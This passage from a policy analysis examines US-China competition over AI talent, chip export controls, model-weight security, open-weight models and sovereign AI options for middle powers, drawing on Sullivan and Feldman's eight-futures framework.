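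The China Initiative is the closest parallel to current AI policy. The US Justice Department launched it in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics were about undisclosed ties to China rather than theft, and several collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 61% had felt pressure to leave the country, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages are probably too high for the whole group. Related work at Stanford found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Initiative began, and two thirds of those who left went to China. Better jobs in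 China and the pandemic could explain part of the rise.

To isolate the effect of related investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 scientists. They compared those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the scientists with Chinese ties became less productive relative to the others, particularly when the study gave more weight to influential papers. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) found harm in China too, where the average quality of publications fell among researchers who had previously worked with Americans. An official who cares only about relative position might accept damage to both countries if China lost more, but neither study shows that it did.

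These effects were probably weaker in AI. Biomedical scientists depend on federal grants, which exposed them to investigators. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, however, 41 of the 87 researchers who stayed worked for companies. Students can't take that route until they have trained.

### American fees and Chinese recruitment

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the United States, initially for a year. Officials later clarified that it did not apply to foreign students who switched to the visa from inside the country. The fee was therefore more of an obstacle to attracting researchers than to keeping them. It was also a heavier burden on employers that pay less. The fee is about five weeks' salary for an AI researcher earning $1 million a year at a company, but more than a year's salary for a new postdoctoral researcher earning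 $70,000 at a university.

An order from Trump's first term also bars some Chinese graduate students because of their links to universities that work with the Chinese military. According to The Economist, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links to Chinese institutions. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that Ma wants the government to repeal Trump's order because America's progress at the frontier depends so much on Chinese talent.

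China, meanwhile, made it easier for young science and technology graduates to come when it introduced the K visa in October 2025, which they can apply for without a Chinese employer. The Qiming Plan, which tries to lure researchers back to China, offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. The 30-to-1 ratio suggests that such offers have so far appealed mainly to people with ties to China. Early-career returnees told The Economist they came back for family and a strong job market, though some still thought America had the better research environment.

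China's larger advantage is in training. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. American policy on training is mixed. The STEM Education Coalition's *Building America’s STEM Workforce Starts with STEM Education* praises a July 2026 White House report for supporting apprenticeships and community colleges. But ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank, warns that the administration's proposed cuts to science agencies would weaken the universities that train Americans and attract foreigners.

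### China's travel limits

Beijing has also begun to restrict its own researchers. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict based on their importance to national technology priorities, not on job title alone (Business Today, 2026).

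Other measures, which Beijing has published, make the report more believable. Investment rules that took effect on 1 July restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, or training people across borders, in connection with technologies that China bans from export. Since 15 September China has also been able to stop people who break its export controls from leaving the country.

China's reported limits on AI researchers' travel suggest that officials in Beijing hold something like the shaping view, at least about people. If they thought that AI know-how was already public or bound to leak, they would gain little by keeping engineers at home. They have let Moonshot publish the weights of its best model while reportedly controlling the travel of researchers at other leading companies, which makes sense if they consider a finished model less valuable than the ability to make the next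 one. But the limits may also reflect a fear of losing staff. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 against visiting the United States, partly because it feared that American companies would poach them. A government can have that worry without believing that it can keep its researchers' knowledge secret. China also restricted the travel of other sensitive groups long before this, so the limits may come as much from bureaucratic habit as from a belief about how AI spreads.

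The limits could slow the spread of know-how in both directions. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst at RSIS, a research school in Singapore, who expects students and mid-career engineers to move less, while founders and elite researchers keep finding ways to move. The analyst said that "what stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning the skills people learn by working together.

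Restrictions on leaving China may also hurt Chinese recruitment. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen points out that a scientist who returns to China may lose the freedom to leave again. A Chinese researcher in California who might have tried a job in Beijing for two years now has a reason to stay. If many reason this way, a policy meant to retain talent will discourage some researchers in America from returning to China.

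### Recruitment programmes and targeted screening

Openness carries a security risk, because some of the people a country welcomes will take sensitive knowledge to a rival. *Untangling the Web* (Imbrie and Fedasiuk, 2020) examines three ways the Chinese state acquires foreign technology: scholarships, competitions for entrepreneurs, and investment. One scholarship pays $6,000 to $10,000 to self-funded Chinese doctoral students and postdocs abroad, and encourages them to return or to "serve the country in various forms". Only a third of the 2,500 people who received it between 2014 and 2018 were studying in the United States, so an American ban on recipients would have missed most of them. Imbrie and Fedasiuk conclude that America needs to work with its allies.

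They found too little evidence to judge how much technology the competitions transfer, and few of the winners moved to China. They quoted the head of American counterintelligence as saying in 2019 that "99.9% of Chinese students" were in the country legitimately. They recommended using "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and concentrating on technologies that are still hard to reproduce. They included semiconductor manufacturing among these, but thought machine learning algorithms had already spread widely.

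The official's estimate, taken literally, shows why broad screening works badly. Suppose 100,000 students apply and 100 of them intend to pass on secrets. A check that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 90 real threats and 4,995 innocent people, so fewer than one in fifty of the flagged students is a threat. Now suppose the government checks only the 2,000 who would work on something sensitive, and that 50 of the 100 are among them. The same check flags 45 real threats and about 98 innocent people, so almost one in three is a threat. It misses the other 50, but they have less to steal. A ban on all 100,000 would stop all 100 but also keep out 99,900 legitimate researchers, some of whom would go to work for a rival instead.

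Anna Puglisi of the Hoover Institution thinks Western institutions have been too relaxed. In the National Academies' *The Nature of the Geopolitical Challenge* (2025), the record of a workshop, Puglisi notes that Chinese law requires citizens to share information with the state if it asks. Someone who arrives with no bad intentions could therefore come under pressure later, for instance through relatives in China, and no border check would detect that. Puglisi rejects both "closing our doors" and "closing our eyes", and wants scientific exchanges to be transparent and reciprocal.

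This objection is a reason to control access within a laboratory more than entry to the country. A government can require researchers to disclose foreign funding and contracts, which honest researchers can easily do. Companies can vet the staff who handle model weights, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, whatever their nationality, since an American can sell secrets too. Most students never need access to the weights. Allies can agree on which work is sensitive, so that a recruiter can't avoid the controls by moving from Boston to Toronto. The China Initiative is a warning about enforcement, because honest scientists avoid the whole subject when prosecutors treat a mistake on a disclosure form as espionage.

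Yen would go further and weigh "flight risk" when deciding who gets elite training, with repayment clauses or cooling-off periods for people trained with public money. A repayment clause is mild if it applies to everyone. Judging each person's flight risk would be hard to do without discriminating by ancestry, which Yen opposes, and it might drive away the people it was meant to keep.

### If AI does the research

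AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so it's reasonable to ask whether researchers will remain worth competing for. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in almost no time. A researcher can then complete

1 / (1 − s)

times as many projects as before. If AI does 80% of the work, each researcher gets through five times as much, and if it does 95%, twenty times as much. Until AI can do all of the work, losing a good researcher costs a laboratory more than it used to. Once it can do everything, the formula no longer applies and the researcher's contribution may fall to nothing.

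A shortage of chips could make researchers less valuable sooner. Twenty times as many projects need roughly twenty times as many experiments, and a laboratory that can't run them gains little from hiring. Partial automation would then favour countries with plenty of compute. It would also make a few people with excellent judgement about which experiments to run more valuable than a large number of competent researchers. That would reduce the advantage China gets from having more graduates, and could make the departure of one researcher like Yang Zhilin matter more.

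Automation would also change how expertise spreads. If an AI system learns how to rescue a failing training run, anyone who copies its weights gets that skill. Controlling that spread would depend less on travel limits and visa rules and more on securing the weights.

A government that expects machines to do AI research soon should prefer measures that work quickly. A visa granted this year can put a researcher in a laboratory next year, whereas a twelve-year-old who gets better mathematics teaching in 2026 might finish a doctorate around 2041. Training people to use AI is a safer investment, because hospitals and factories will need staff who can fit AI into their work whether people or machines invented the technology.

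## How the right mix depends on a government's position and expectations

Many disagreements about AI policy come from different expectations. Someone who thinks that machines will soon do AI research, and that nobody could then catch up with the leader, will accept harsh controls. The same controls look pointless to someone who expects rivals to copy every advance within months. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, presents a framework for making these assumptions explicit. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, when the current chip controls began, and Feldman had built AI systems for the US government.

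### Eight possible futures

Sullivan and Feldman describe eight futures by combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether catching up with a breakthrough will be easy or hard, and whether China is racing to the frontier. They define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself. If AI levels off, it stops advancing for a long period, though it may still be superb at some tasks and poor at others. If China isn't racing, it puts its resources into using AI widely and copies American advances later.

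| AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach it first, restrict chips as tightly as possible, and explore mutual restraint with China |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down where safety requires it |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread, while staying at the frontier |
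| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide how to use a brief lead, for example to build defences |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep chip controls, but spread American AI quickly at home and abroad |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and share access selectively |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread American systems, and consider publishing safe ones |
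| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

Officials would start with the future they think most likely and check whether each policy makes sense in it. They would then look at the most dangerous futures, even unlikely ones, and favour measures that work in several futures or that they could reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that these futures had become more or less likely, such as a change in how fast developers replicate each other's advances.

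### A race in which catching up is hard

Suppose superintelligence is within reach, China is racing, and copying a breakthrough takes years because a rival needs the chips, data, engineers and experience behind a model as well as the model itself. Even a narrow American lead could then be decisive, and anything that slows China prolongs that lead. In this case, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the chip supply chain, and protect model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage.

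Officials would also consider a project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, possibly with emergency powers over industry. They would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner. They would also need to talk to China, because fast-moving systems could cause accidents. Both countries might agree to pause while their safety methods caught up, but each would gain so much by cheating that the agreement would be fragile. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it.

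If AI progress levels off, a lead is worth less and the advice is milder. Export controls are still useful, but Washington has to make sure they don't obstruct sales of American systems abroad. Washington would worry less about losing control of AI and more about people misusing it.

### A race in which catching up is easy

Sullivan and Feldman think the main task is resilience if China is racing and can quickly match an American breakthrough by stealing weights, distilling the model or training cleverly on older chips. The United States would then prepare its computer networks, infrastructure, armed forces and defences against disease for whatever AI makes possible. A secret national project would be poor value because others would soon copy whatever it built. Private investors might also stop funding development if rivals copied each product before its developer could profit.

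The United States would still have to keep up with the frontier, because it would be vulnerable as long as a rival was ahead. Sullivan and Feldman call this racing defensively, meaning that each advance in AI should come with new protection against it. They also think an agreement with China becomes somewhat more likely in this future, since both governments would fear what terrorists and rogue states could do with superintelligence.

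The value of chip controls depends on why catching up is easy. The controls are useless if China has built a good substitute for American chips, but they can still delay China if its developers are catching up by copying models or ideas.

If AI levels off in this future, secrecy protects little, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest publishing or widely licensing safe versions of important American systems. Since users can remove a published model's safeguards, a "safe" version would have to be one that lacks the dangerous skill, or one released when society can already withstand that skill.

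Sullivan and Feldman concede that American policy can itself make catching up harder or easier, which complicates their test. A government that assumes catching up is easy may drop its chip controls and so make the assumption true. A government that assumes it is hard may impose controls that work for a few years but help to create a Chinese chip industry that makes catching up easier later. Officials should therefore estimate how likely catching up is to be easy or hard under each policy they are considering. Beijing's decision to race also depends partly on how hard it expects catching up to be.

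### The instruments compared

The table applies the question about catching up to the main instruments open to a government that has frontier developers.

| Instrument | If catching up is hard | If catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Very useful, because the rival can't replace the chips | Useless if the rival has its own chips, but may buy time if it copies models |
| Protecting weights from theft | Very useful, because a thief gets something it could not build | Saves a few months at most |
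| Blocking distillation | Protects one part of a lead that has other supports | Most useful if distillation is the reason catching up is easy |
| Limits on publishing weights | Can last while few developers could publish an equivalent | Can briefly delay the first dangerous open model |
| Defences against misuse | Useful, and there is more time to build them | Essential, and there is less time |
| Incident channels and norms | Reduce the risk of accidents between a few leading states | Help states to act together against criminals, but more parties must take part |
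| Attracting and training researchers | Helps to keep the lead | Helps a country to use and defend against AI that everyone has |
| Exports of AI | Useful, as long as they don't give away the lead | Central, because rivals will soon sell something similar |

Defences, researchers and incident channels are worth funding whether catching up is easy or hard. Protecting weights and limiting their publication are useful mostly if catching up is hard. The same is true of chip controls, except that they can also slow a rival that copies models but lacks its own chips. A commentary in Just Security argues that export controls may delay rivals but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because innovation is now spread around the world. That conclusion follows if catching up is easy in every respect, but the evidence does not show that it is.

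The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, within a day of its release in July, displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. Kimi K3 was weaker than the best closed models at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. It also took over AISI's simulated company network only once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Catching up in hacking took longer than in website building, but by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Mythos 5.

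Sullivan and Feldman accept that each of their questions could have intermediate answers. But both answers can also be true of the same rival, if it matches the leader's best model but can run far fewer copies. A government may therefore need, in the same year, both resilience against a single capable model and chip controls to prevent a rival from running a million copies of it.

### Weighing the futures without probabilities

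Sullivan and Feldman urge officials to think in probabilities but don't offer any. Others also avoid estimates. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), for example, examines how human-level AI would affect US-China competition without judging whether or when such AI will arrive. This is understandable, but a planner needs at least a rough estimate to choose between policies.

Let p be the probability that catching up is hard. A policy is worth adopting if

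p × H + (1 − p) × E > K

where H is its benefit if catching up is hard, E is its benefit if catching up is easy, and K is its cost. Suppose a chip control costs 10 in lost trade, and is worth 30 if catching up is hard but only 5 if it is easy. An official who puts p at 30% expects a benefit of 12.5 and should adopt the control. If the same official tested it only against the more likely future, the benefit would be 5 and the control would look like a mistake. In this example the control is worth its cost whenever p is above 20%.

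Sullivan and Feldman recommend checking the dangerous futures as well as the likely one, which guards against this error. But this check doesn't tell officials how much to spend on a danger they consider unlikely. Two officials could use the framework correctly and still disagree about the Manhattan Project because one puts the chance of a decisive lead at 2% and the other at 40%. They could at least use the framework to identify the source of their disagreement.

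### Governments with nothing to withhold

In all eight futures, success means an American advantage over China, so much of the advice is no use to other governments. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. A country without a frontier developer or a chip industry can't contain AI, and other governments may deny it access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that when the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its models, customers who used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

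If catching up is easy, such a country has more suppliers and better open models, but criminals can use those models too. If catching up is hard, fewer attackers have the best models, but the country depends on one or two foreign governments. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that if AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski fear that a state could face both problems at once, losing the best models for defence while its attackers use open models that are nearly as good.

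Governments have responded with projects they call sovereign AI, but these projects have very different aims. Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, defines sovereignty as a country's ability to design, train and run advanced AI systems itself. Only two countries come close to that standard, and even the United States relies on chips made in Taiwan. Most governments want something less ambitious, which CNAS describes as the ability to run, change and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign company's service.

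CNAS has counted 184 such projects. Roughly half of its infrastructure and model projects involve an American company, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. A national data centre can therefore free a country from American cloud companies while leaving it dependent on American chips. This is still a gain, because a supplier can cut off a cloud service overnight, whereas chips already installed keep working.

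### Relying on an ally

Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How U.S.-Chinese Competition Could Leave Most Countries Behind*, a summary of an essay by Winter-Levy and Leicht, lists three options for other countries: align with the United States or China, play them off against each other, or build more of their own technology. Alignment gives a country the best models soonest, but the country gives up some independence. The United Arab Emirates, for example, got American support for a huge AI campus after accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

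Britain, a rich US ally, can pay to run models, test them and train people to use them, but it can't buy a guarantee that Washington will never withdraw access. It plans to spend £2 billion on expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

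Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that states that depend on foreign AI seek published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions for allies. Such promises would help, but allies may not fully trust them, as Europe showed when it decided to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. A prudent government would also tell its hospitals and power companies to use at least two suppliers and to practise switching to a model that runs domestically.

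### Open models as insurance

An open-weight model is the obvious fallback, since no government can switch off a copy a ministry has already downloaded. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) cites a study in which Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. The data came from OpenRouter, a service popular with software developers, so they may not represent all users. Governments have been more cautious about using Chinese models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) found them in the projects of only six countries, and three fifths of the foreign models that governments had adapted were American.

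The weakness of the insurance is that Beijing may stop supplying new models. On 8 July Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included banning public release, according to The Wire China (2026). Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that the most powerful Chinese models will not stay freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the export controls that Beijing proposed in October as a potential shift away from its long support for open models. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry.

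The immediate loss would be smaller than this suggests. Existing copies would keep working, though they would fall further behind the frontier each month. Users could also switch to American open models. By Raschka's December figures, that would have set them back about 12 weeks in general ability. The setback would probably grow, because American open developers could no longer learn from new Chinese models.

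The United States could also cut off access to Chinese open-weight models, and in July it was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that if the United States decides which open models its allies may use, an ally's main supplier and its fallback both depend on American decisions. They advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and own enough chips to run them.

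Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At the rental prices RUSI gave for eight high-end chips, 64 would cost about £3 million a year, and a government serving many hospitals and ministries would need several such clusters. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for running models would cost from tens of millions of dollars to the low hundreds of millions. Most middle-sized countries could afford that, whereas a frontier training cluster costs billions.

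Free models can also create less visible forms of dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares them with Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment and argues that Chinese companies give away the weights to sell related products. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly warns Europe against swapping one dependency for another. The risk is greatest for a country that also buys Chinese cloud services. A country that runs the weights on its own machines can replace the model later, although it must retest everything it built on the old one.

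A few governments train small models from scratch. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3. They can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted a national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than a model from Meta. But such a small model would be little help against an attacker with a frontier model.

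### Niche strengths and swing states

Some countries without frontier models make something the leading AI countries need. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines and Taiwan has TSMC's chips. Goujon and colleagues add less famous products, such as gas turbines, older types of chip and telecoms equipment. A government can use such a product to bargain for access to frontier models, as long as the buyer can't easily find another supplier.

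*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies how "technological swing states", which have technical ability but avoid committing fully to either the United States or China, gain influence. South Korea, for example, makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. In 2024 over half of its chip exports went to China, but it relies on the United States for security. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea kept its ties with China without defying the controls. It obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment to their Chinese factories, which gave them time to adjust.

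Singapore has less to lose by working with both sides, because its strengths are in data centres, undersea cables and rules, which are easier to adapt than a chip factory. Foreign companies can't inspect how a complex AI model reaches its answers, so they value Singapore's audits and certificates. India tries to influence what governments discuss. Tran credits it with using the 2023 G20 summit to move discussion of AI from security towards development. The 2026 New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits, fits this account.

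Three cases can't show how well such strategies work in general, and Tran does not offer a full causal theory. The Korean case shows their limits, since the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the waivers. Most countries also have no equivalent of Samsung, so if they play the two powers off against each other, they may only annoy both.

### Shared computing, defence and common rules

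Small countries can share the cost of computing power. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 AI chips each, and Xinhua reported in November that the EU now wants seven, which would have about 700,000 chips in total. A single American data centre, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000, and its owner plans to expand it to a million. Europe would still import the chips and pay about twice the American price for electricity.

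Shared computing power makes more sense for running models than for competing to build the most advanced ones. One gigafactory could house about 1,500 clusters of the minimum size that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, enough to keep essential services going in many countries if the US government cut off access to American models. The countries sharing it would have to agree in advance on who gets the chips in a crisis, when all of them would want more.

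Defence needs the least cooperation from others. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on the basic security of essential services almost certainly protects a poorer country better today than a pound spent on training a model. Reviewing logs and deciding which software flaws to patch first rarely require the best AI, so an older open model is often good enough. Defensive measures stay useful whether catching up is easy or hard, and whatever the US and Chinese governments decide about access.

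Dependent countries could also agree on common rules for their suppliers, such as notice before any withdrawal and emergency access for hospitals and security teams. A small country has little bargaining power alone, but the countries in CNAS's count together produce 90% of the world's economic output outside the United States and China. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. CNAS advises Washington to make access more predictable, because no country, not even a close ally, will accept complete dependence on American AI. Commercial interests did not stop the US government from issuing its order in June 2026. A supplier would have more reason to hesitate before withdrawing access if its customers had already practised working without its AI.
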